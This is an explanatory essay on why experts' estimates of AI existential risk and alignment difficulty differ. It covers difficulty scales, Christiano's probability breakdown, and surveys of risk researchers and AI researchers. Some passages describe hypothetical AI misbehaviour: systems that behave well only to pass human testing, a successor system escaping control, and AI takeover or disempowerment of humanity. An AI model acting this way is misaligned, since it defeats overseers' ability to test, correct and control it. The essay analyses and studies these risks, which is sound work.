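# Expert disagreement about how hard AI alignment is, and why estimates of existential risk differ so widely

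## What the question asks and what the probabilities measure

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for decades over whether it could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Many state their view as a probability, informally called p(doom), and their figures span nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, has put his at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems and the founder of the company AMI Labs, thinks any figure is a wild guess but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which collects both statements, also lists Elon Musk at around 20%, Anthropic head Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%.

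These people were not all answering the same question. An interviewer for Info-Tech Research Group described Yampolskiy's figure to him as the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI within the next hundred years, and he replied that the interviewer should keep adding nines. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Someone could consistently hold Hubinger's estimate for the decade and a far higher one for the century. Amodei's 25%, in the same article, is his chance that things go "really, really badly", which does not specify an event. Hinton agrees with LeCun about the quality of all such numbers, and told CNN that people who give them are reporting a gut feeling.

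### Alignment, misalignment and existential catastrophe

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. It is misaligned if it pursues something else. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, defines an aligned system more loosely, as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity. Both definitions leave open whose intentions or values count and whether they are good, so a system that helps someone build a biological weapon can still be aligned.

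Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses a chess comparison to explain why alignment might get harder as systems improve. A grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves, but a novice can hardly tell when a grandmaster has made one. Developers can still read most of what current systems do and correct it. With a system far more capable than human experts, they would be in the novice's position, and if its goals conflicted with theirs, they might not find out in time.

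An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of the future's potential value. The second category includes a world in which AI systems hold power permanently and people live on as their dependants, or a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. The term p(doom) has no agreed definition. Many people who talk of doom mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

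### Why difficulty and p(doom) come apart

Alignment difficulty is a technical matter of how much research, time and caution it would take to make very capable AI systems reliably aligned. To forecast the probability of doom, or p(doom), a person also needs a view on whether and how soon anyone will build very powerful AI, who will build it, how governments and the public will respond, and which outcomes count as doom.

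People who agree about the technical risk can still give very different probabilities of an AI takeover. Suppose two people think a superhuman system built with today's methods would have a 60% chance of permanently taking control. The first is 90% sure that some company will build one this century. The second expects governments to forbid it and puts that probability at only 20%. Their probabilities of an AI takeover by this route are then 54% and 12%. Experiments on neural networks would not settle their disagreement, which is only about whether such a system will be built.

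Existential risk also depends on misuse, which could happen even if alignment were solved. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* is an essay disputing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, which holds that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The essay gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower humanity, and about an 8% chance that AI will be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If we simply add the two, solving alignment would leave about three quarters of the total risk.

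### Two sharper versions of the question

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, included "How hard is alignment?" in a list of research topics but acknowledged that the question is vague. He suggested two more specific versions. The first is what proportion of the value of a top-tier future we should expect to lose because of misaligned AI. The second is how far developers would have to slow or delay transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) to bring the probability of a world run by misaligned AI below some chosen level.

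The version about lost value usefully counts partial losses. A 20% chance of losing everything and a 40% chance of losing half give an expected loss of 40%, while an estimate of extinction risk might include only the 20%. But the answer still depends on how careful developers are, so it resembles a p(doom) restricted to misalignment. The version about delay, which is answered in years, comes closer to measuring difficulty itself. Its weakness is that the answer depends on the level of risk considered acceptable. Someone who would accept a 10% risk and someone who insists on 0.1% will name very different delays even if they hold identical beliefs about the technology.

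Karnofsky wanted to know how hard alignment is because the answer affects whether to prioritize coordination and slower development (his "caution frame") or to care most about who develops transformative AI first (his "competition frame"). When he wrote the list, he knew of fewer than ten people trying to produce research that would substantially change readers' minds about this.

### Olah's scale and Martin's levels

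The best-known picture of the disagreement is a graph that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted in 2023. It places views of how hard alignment is along a line with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the question in computer science of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mathematicians have worked on it for 55 years without an answer.

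The graph elaborates on a set of scenarios that Anthropic had published a few months earlier. In the optimistic scenarios, existing methods already largely suffice. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, and Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the judging by written principles. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one. Anthropic adds that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. When a reader asked how likely the company thought each scenario was, Olah answered that his colleagues' views averaged out to something close to a uniform prior, which puts roughly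 equal weight on every possibility, with little evidence so far to shift it.

More than two years later, Hubinger (2025) was still near that position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He calls most current language models pretty well aligned. If the only task is to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, he thinks the difficulty of alignment is somewhere between trivial and steam engine. But he sees little evidence to rule out an Apollo-sized problem. He doubts that the difficulty reaches P versus NP, though he doesn't exclude it.

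Some readers take the marks on the line as a crude count of working hours. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million, and P versus NP has taken 3,000 to 6,000 so far. Its estimate for AI safety to date is 3,600 to 27,000. The essay concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo, with perhaps 10% to 20% of the work done. These figures are very rough because they come largely from asking chatbots, whose estimates for AI safety did not always overlap.

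Beyond Apollo, the scale stops measuring effort and starts measuring the need for a new idea that money cannot reliably buy. P versus NP has taken a tiny fraction of Apollo's labour and remains unsolved. A person who says "Apollo" and a person who says "P versus NP" therefore disagree about what kind of help would be useful, as well as how much. Arbital's *Difficulty of AI alignment*, a page from an online encyclopedia, separates further kinds of difficulty that a single scale combines. A problem may be easy for people who foresee it but still catch everyone else out, because early fixes fail to carry over to later systems. Or it may be solvable with extra work, but require so much that careless rivals gain a head start.

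Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, replaces Olah's analogies with techniques. Each level names the method that would be enough to align transformative AI:

| Levels | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | No special effort (1), human feedback (2), or feedback that AI systems help to supply (3) |
| 4–5 | Scalable oversight, meaning methods by which people, helped by AI, judge work they could not judge unaided (4); the same with AI systems also researching better oversight (5) |
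| 6–7 | Tools that inspect a system's internal workings (6); contained experiments on dangerous systems (7) |
| 8–10 | Theory worked out in advance (8), an alternative to deep learning (9), or nothing at all (10) |

The thresholds at levels 3 and 7 matter more than the individual steps. Above level 3, good behaviour under human testing no longer shows that a system is aligned, because a system that understands its situation may behave well only to pass. Martin assumes that above level 7, a sudden jump in capability makes earlier methods obsolete. The scale ranks the levels but doesn't measure the distance between them, and he suspects large gaps between 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. In 2023 he placed the methods companies were using between levels 2 and 3.

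Martin also has to say how well a method must work, which people disagree about too. A strict standard requires the method to keep working however intelligent the system becomes, while a looser one requires only that it align a system capable enough to reduce the overall risk, for example by taking over alignment research. Someone who holds the looser standard will call the same problem easier. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, the 2024 sequel to Martin's post, reports no consensus on where the true difficulty lies.

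Even if experts agreed on how hard alignment is, they could still disagree about p(doom). Hubinger does not expect humanity to fail in a steam-engine world. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay written in reply to him, predicts that in such a world we probably still die, and describes two ways this could happen. Developers might align one system, scale up, and find that their methods fail on its successor, which escapes before anyone can make the small changes needed to fix them. Or the leading company might know what to do but skip it because it fears a competitor.

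A commenter objected that a fair reading of Olah's scale already counts the first danger as difficulty, because a problem people must get right without a trial run is harder than building a steam engine. That seems correct, so part of the dispute is over what to call "difficulty". The objection doesn't apply to the second danger, which concerns what companies would do with a solution they already had.

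### One person, several probabilities

Paul Christiano shows how much spread definitions can produce on their own. He formerly led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, and he joined the company's board in September 2026. In April 2023 he gave several figures on a podcast. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity* put a 50% chance in its headline, from his remark about a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. The same article quotes him as giving a 10–20% chance of AI takeover. Bove (2023), covering the interview for Fortune, led with the takeover scenario. Christiano then wrote a short post on his views about "doom" to clear up the confusion, and listed these probabilities:

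| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| – by systems that people build | 15% |
| – by later systems that AI builds | 7% |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano used "powerful" to mean capable enough to make human labour obsolete. His 46% consists of 22% for AI takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future during very fast technological change, such as a permanent dystopia. More than half of the 46% therefore involves no AI takeover. A list of p(doom) estimates could accurately quote Christiano at 11%, 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on how its compiler defines doom. One reader of the post wrote that he had thought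 the number was closer to 20% than 50%.

Christiano did not want anyone to rely on the figures. He said they were precise to half a significant figure, that he might answer 50% one day and 66% the next, and that only the 15% estimate had much to do with his work.

The figures also assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. Christiano raised his 15% for systems that people build to about 50% when a reader asked about a world in which nobody tries, though he doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent situation. The reader put the risk above 95%, which looked like a real disagreement until he explained that his figure assumed people do try but their measures are insufficient. Christiano's statement on joining OpenAI's board is also conditional. Axios quotes him as expecting permanent loss of control if we build superintelligence "without more robust alignment". Someone compiling estimates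 could mistakenly record that as a p(doom) well above 50%, although it is compatible with everything in his table.

In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an alignment researcher at a major AI company also gave different probabilities for different outcomes: a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it would permanently disempower humanity by then. Changing the outcome can therefore multiply one person's estimate by three or four, which is enough to account for much of the difference between the public figures in the middle of the range. It explains little about the extreme estimates. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is for extinction, the narrowest of the usual meanings, so a broader definition could only raise it.

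## Surveys of people who work on AI risk

Most public figures come from individuals who chose to give one, and reporters sometimes present one person's number as a whole group's. A summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes an estimate of more than 10% for extinction "this decade" to AI safety researchers at Anthropic. In the article itself, only Hubinger gives that number, and he was talking about the next ten years. A survey avoids this problem by asking everyone in a group the same question, but the answers still depend on who is in the group, who replies, and how each person understands the question.

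### Bensinger's 2021 survey

*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) reports 44 responses to two questions that Rob Bensinger sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed the survey on to their colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. No respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation.

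For both questions, respondents estimated the chance that the future will be worth "drastically less than it could have been". The cause in the research question was humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and in the misalignment question it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. For the research question, respondents were told in a note to compare our future with that of a similar world that had made a huge effort. They could imagine ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 subjective years, well before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work.

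Bensinger asked both questions because someone might expect misaligned AI to ruin the future even after an effort on that scale. The gap between a person's two answers is a rough sign of how much of the danger they think research alone can't remove. Of the 43 people who gave single numbers, 12 gave a figure for misalignment at least 20 percentage points above their other answer. The widest gap was between 20% and 90%, from someone who considered technical research necessary but nowhere near sufficient. A MIRI researcher who answered 26% and 66% explained that developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, that aligned systems might always be less capable and so lose out to competitors, or that alignment might be impossible.

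The mean answers were about 30% for the research question and 40% for the misalignment question, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Answers to the misalignment question ranged from 2% to 98%, with nine people at 10% or lower and 18 at 50% or higher. The table breaks down the individual answers, which Bensinger published without names. It leaves out one person who gave only ranges. The two people from CHAI, whose answers to the misalignment question were 15% and 63%, appear only in the row for technical researchers.

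| Group | People | Median, research question | Median, misalignment question | Range, misalignment question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% | 66–98% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% | 26% | 2–30% |
| FHI | 10 | 10% | 15% | 10–56% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 17.5% | 42.5% | 6–50% |
| No affiliation given | 16 | 20% | 35% | 3–95% |
| Technical researchers only | 26 | 22.5% | 35% | 2–98% |
| Strategy or governance researchers only | 10 | 12% | 16.5% | 6–95% |

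The lowest answer from MIRI is more than twice the highest from OpenAI. All the respondents had spent time on the same problem, and most could read the same arguments online. Their employers may have hired people who already agreed, or colleagues may have persuaded one another. Either way, five similar answers from one organization are weaker evidence than five similar answers from people who never met. Employer explains only part of the spread, though, since FHI's ten respondents alone ranged from 10% to 56%.

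Technical researchers gave higher estimates than people who work on strategy and governance. Excluding MIRI staff lowers the technical median from 35% to 30%, so they account for a little of the difference. The survey included only ten strategy researchers, which is too few to establish a general difference between the two kinds of work.

In 2017, Bensinger estimated that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would see a greater than 10% chance that unsolved technical problems permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. The survey provided a rough test of this estimate. Only 11 (58%) of the 19 respondents from those organisations who did technical or strategy work answered the research question with a probability above 10%, including 10 of the 15 technical researchers. Bensinger attributed the error partly to changes in the field since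 2017, and wrote that he should have hedged more.

The individual answers make his miss look less serious. Five of the eight people who fell short answered exactly 10%. If he had predicted "at least 10%", 16 of the 19 (84%) would have qualified, and he would have been right. People favour round numbers when they guess, so the share of experts reported as "above 10%" can depend heavily on whether answers of exactly 10% count.

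### How respondents read the questions

Some respondents explained how they had understood the wording, and Bensinger published many of their comments. One person who answered 50% to the misalignment question had included futures in which nobody ever develops sufficiently advanced AI, since those futures also fall far short of what was possible. They would have answered about 15% on the narrower reading they found most plausible. Another, who answered 20% to both questions, was unsure whether "drastically less than it could have been" meant a great future that could have been far better or a world that AI has destroyed, so they tried to give an answer between the two.

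The word "intended" was also ambiguous. One respondent who answered 96% expected developers not to care what their systems would do, but counted the result as unintended because the developers would still not have expected to die. Without that assumption, the answer would have been about 85%. A researcher at FHI pointed out that deployers may intend something bad for the world, in which case a disobedient AI could be an improvement. Reading the question literally would have lowered the researcher's answer from 56% to 38%.

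In the discussion that followed, a reader asked how much of the future's value has to disappear before the loss is "drastic". Bensinger said that losing 10% of all reachable galaxies would clearly be an existential catastrophe. Others replied that the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for cases where most of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains. Bensinger had left the threshold vague because he thought it hardly matters to someone who expects a failure with AGI to destroy 98% or more of the value. But someone who expects a mediocre future could give a low or a high answer depending on the threshold, without changing any belief about AI.

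Several people also doubted that they had a stable number to report. One had spent about three minutes on the question. Another gave answers to the nearest three percentage points, but warned that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could change those answers by tens of points. The respondent who gave ranges wrote 10% to 90% for misalignment, and felt that something "pathological" happened whenever they tried to answer. The published averages don't show this uncertainty, so a difference of five or ten points between surveys is very hard to interpret.

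### Which catastrophe people expect

Nine months before Bensinger, three other researchers had surveyed much of the same community about which disasters it had in mind. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report answers from 75 of the 135 safety and governance researchers they contacted in August 2020. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to have been the cause:

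- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. The survey called this "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's book.
- Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
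- A war between humans, made worse by AI, causes the catastrophe.
- Somebody misuses AI deliberately, outside such a war.

The median answers were nearly equal across the five scenarios, at 10% to 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Individual answers varied much more. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three of the options 10% or less. The average distance of answers from the mean was 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the option. If respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different option, that distance would have been about 28 points. On some options, then, respondents were well over a third of the way to complete polarisation.

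Carlier, Clarke and Schuett told respondents to assume an AI catastrophe, so the disagreement they found about its cause is separate from any disagreement about the total risk. Two people could put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20%, with one placing 70% of that on war and the other 70% on a single hostile system. The first person would then give a 14% probability to catastrophe through war and at most 6% to catastrophe through misaligned AI. Proof that alignment is easy would leave most of the first person's estimate unchanged but could remove most of the second's. The median respondent put half the probability on the first three scenarios combined, which are the ones about misalignment.

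Few respondents were sure of these answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). Most (69%) also said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario, the best known in the field, since they started working on AI risk. The survey's organisers warned that some may have done so because they had come to expect another disaster to happen first, not because they found the scenario less plausible in itself.

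The same survey asked for the total probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and one of its organisers gave the results when people began comparing it with Bensinger's. The median was 10% and the mean 23%. Bensinger's median for misalignment alone was three times as large, even though this survey's figures should have been higher because its question also covered war and misuse.

The larger share of MIRI staff in Bensinger's survey explains part of the difference. They made up five of the 27 people who gave an affiliation, compared with only one of 43 in the earlier survey. But the median in Bensinger's sample is still 26% without MIRI staff and people who gave no affiliation. Another possible reason Bensinger gave is that he let people write any number, while the earlier survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could suggest that low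 answers are normal. He also accepted that some people might have given higher answers because they knew he worked at MIRI or had followed the online argument that led to his survey.

Social pressure can also push estimates down. One person who took the 2020 survey later recalled feeling uneasy about entering 65% when they expected reputable colleagues to enter 10%, even though they believed the survey was anonymous. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributed, but overlapping groups surveyed within a year gave medians of 10% and 30%, which shows how much an "expert estimate" can depend on survey design.

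### The 2026 Summit survey

The most recent large set of answers comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leading figures in the field, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The most common answers were in the twenties, but nine people gave 70% or more.

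As in 2021, people disagreed about what counted. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future in which humanity's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. When the results appeared online, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's guess that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to human extinction. Together these estimates imply about a 9% risk of extinction from such a takeover, so the phrase "or permanent disempowerment" can greatly change someone's answer.

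The surveyed attendees also estimated when there would be a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Their median answer was 2033. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in timelines would then account for only about 6% of the variation in these attendees' risk estimates.

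Their views on resources are harder to reconcile with the risk figures. The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should give each problem more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. When attendees chose up to three fields that most deserved significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen, well behind advocacy and policy.

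The attendees may still have thought alignment was hard. They could consider misalignment the largest danger and still think the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, because misalignment already gets most of the attention. The question was also ambiguous. One commenter suspected that some people had voted for more of everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget, where any increase requires a cut. The memos that attendees wrote for the meeting are better evidence of how hard they thought alignment was. Some attendees described alignment as solvable and said developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour seen in recent models. Others wrote that current models are meaningfully misaligned, in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if the models were more capable.

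The main criticism of the survey was about its choice of participants. A commenter argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they held the same set of ideas, which he associated with effective altruism and with shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford. He said the organisers then recommended memos by some of this group's central figures, polled the guests, and presented the results as the views of "leaders and key thinkers". He guessed that the group represents perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. He also noted that widely read memos had promoted the highest-scoring item, AI-enabled human takeover, as a priority.

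One of the organisers agreed that the description of the guests was fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied. Attendees' own votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. This is a reasonable defence of the resource results, but not of the risk estimates, where the problem is who was invited. Another commenter named MIRI, the campaigners of Pause AI, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study risks from many interacting AI systems, and Anthropic as five groups with distinct views. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

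### Whether opinion changed between 2021 and 2026

The Summit figures look slightly more optimistic than the answers to Bensinger's misalignment question. The median fell from 30% in 2021 to 25% in 2026, and the mean fell from 40% to 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 63% in 2021 and from 14% to 50% in 2026.

None of this is good evidence that people in the field became less worried. Bensinger set no time limit and counted any drastic loss of value, both of which should raise his figures relative to the Summit's. But he counted only losses due to misaligned AI, whereas the Summit question did not mention AI, and one attendee was thinking mainly of nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation. These differences affect the comparison in opposite directions, by unknown amounts. The samples also differ, and neither survey followed the same people over time, so worry could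 easily have risen despite the fall of five points.

It is much clearer that disagreement has persisted, because each survey shows a wide range of answers on its own. In 2021, when the best language models could barely write a working program, people who worked on AI risk gave answers from 2% to 98%. By February 2026, AI systems were writing much of the software at the companies that built them, and answers from a similar community still ranged from 5% to 95%. If the progress in between had settled how dangerous AI is, we would expect the answers near at least one end of that range to have disappeared.

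### Self-selection

People who consider AI harmless seldom make a career of reducing existential risk from it. Any survey of risk researchers therefore leaves out most of the people who found the arguments unconvincing, and its average risk estimate will be higher than the average among everyone who has considered them. The Summit's organisers acknowledged this about their own figures. A commenter added that the same applies to timelines, since people who expect AGI to be far away have less reason to work on its dangers. People who care mainly about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

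Nonresponse can add further selection bias. About 62% of the people Bensinger contacted never replied, and he warned that people's views may have influenced whether they replied. He checked whether his colleagues at MIRI were especially likely to reply. They made up about 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, a difference too small to distort the result much.

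Surveying only people who work on AI risk raises the average estimate more than it explains the spread. Everyone in these samples had chosen to work on AI risk, yet their estimates differed by a factor of nearly fifty. People who give low estimates also work on the problem. The OpenAI researcher who gave the lowest answers, about 2% to each question, wrote that safety required taking even probabilities that small quite seriously.

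Researchers may also be adjusting their views to a consensus that doesn't exist. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally did not expect AGI within five years, but wrongly believed that their colleagues did. If they also misjudge one another's views on risk, a newcomer who defers to the field's apparent view would adopt a view that most of its researchers don't hold, and would then report it in the next survey.

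Researchers outside the field give much lower figures. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of AI researchers in general, the median for extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction was about 5%. People who study the risks may have found real dangers that others have missed, or they may have chosen the field because they were already worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned, which we would expect in either case. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to record people's estimates before and after they encountered the arguments.

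## Surveys of AI researchers in general

Katja Grace has led four surveys for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, to hear from people who haven't made a career of AI risk. Her team writes to every researcher it can reach who recently published at leading AI venues, whatever their subject. Few of them work on safety. In 2023, only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

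### The 2023 survey

In 2023 AI Impacts sent a survey to about 20,000 people who had published at six venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the survey and its results. To test how much wording mattered, each respondent was randomly given one of three versions of a question about human extinction. All respondents also received a more general question, which asked them to suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one.

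| What respondents estimated | People | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

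The answers about loss of control are too high to be consistent with the others. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, but the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered each version of the question, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the groups should have held similar views. Perhaps naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine.

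The difference is also smaller than the medians suggest. People favour round numbers, so few choose anything between 5% and 10%. If 47% of a group answer 10% or more, the median is 5%, but if 51% do, it is 10%. A difference of four percentage points in the share of people who answer 10% or more therefore looks like a doubling of the risk.

The mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, more than three times the median. This happens when most answers are low and a few are very high. Suppose nine researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 80%. The median is the fifth answer, 5%, but the mean is 16%, and more than half of it comes from the person who said 80%. If that person changed their answer to 20%, the mean would fall to about 9% and the median would still be 5%. The real answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial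 intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares them with answers from chatbots.

The median describes a typical respondent. The mean suits someone who has no idea which researcher to believe and so gives them all equal weight, but it gives a lot of influence to anyone who writes 50% to mean "I don't know". An article that reports only one of them can make the same survey seem reassuring or alarming, depending on which it reports.

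The format of the question also affected the mean. For the general question, the mean was only 9%, even though respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, which should have raised their estimates. A likely reason is that they had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Someone who might answer 50% when asked only about extinction would have to leave just 50% for the other four outcomes.

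One set of questions dealt more directly with how hard alignment is. Respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, perhaps because they expected to have decades to solve it.

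### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the first extinction question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

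The median answer doubled from 5% to 10% in a year, but this reflected a small change in responses. In 2023, about 46.5% of respondents across the three versions of the question had already answered at least 10%, and an increase of four or five percentage points took that share past half. Between 2022 and 2023, the share giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome changed more, falling from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%.

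The increase in 2024 is probably too large to be sampling noise, but the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, so the people who replied may have differed from those who replied in 2023. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate most of the events that made AI risk front-page news in 2026.

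In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the political commentator Richard Hanania reports that a quarter of the 2024 answers put the risk at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the quartiles were 14% and 50%, and nobody who shared an answer gave less than 5%. The questions differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, about a quarter of ordinary AI researchers gave an answer at least as high as the Summit's median of 25%. The groups differ most clearly at the low end, since many AI researchers think the risk is negligible and the Summit's results include nobody with that view.

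Hanania concludes that non-experts can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that these experts agree on nothing. Although they do disagree about the size of the risk, 72% wanted more AI safety research in 2024. They split almost evenly on how fast AI should progress over the next five years, with 34% preferring faster progress, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace.

### Whether the questions suggest the threat

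In 2023, AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". On this view, asking researchers for the probability that AI will end humanity implies that this is a serious possibility, and someone who had never considered it may feel that answering 0% would be careless.

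AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives several reasons to trust the results. The randomly assigned versions of the extinction question all had medians of 5% or 10%, as the table above shows. The general question, which gives good outcomes as much space as bad ones, also had a median of 5%. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before they saw any mention of extinction. AI Impacts had also tested the questions on people who explained aloud what they thought each one meant.

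This evidence shows that small changes of wording make little difference, but it doesn't address Dietterich's main point, because all four questions mention human extinction. If mentioning extinction raises people's estimates, it would raise them in every version. The general question is the best of the four tests because respondents could choose among outcomes, but it still gave extinction as its example.

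Surveys by other researchers seem to show somewhat less concern. Grace and colleagues describe a 2019 survey of people who had published at two of the same conferences. It used the same five outcomes as AI Impacts' general question, and the median probability of an extremely bad one was 2%. In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But "plausible" has no fixed probability, so someone who put the risk at 5% could have answered either way.

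A more serious problem is that people may be bad at expressing small probabilities. In an experiment discussed by AI Impacts, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for an answer in the form "1 in X". These respondents' estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. If AI researchers behaved similarly, a median of 5% could fall to a tiny fraction of 1%.

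AI Impacts doubts that the question's format explains its results, and knows of no other study that has found this effect. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who had not, whereas their estimates should be lower if reflection corrected an initial mistake. These arguments are good for people who already had a tiny number in mind, but weaker for those who had no number in mind until the survey asked for one, because the format could then largely determine their answer.

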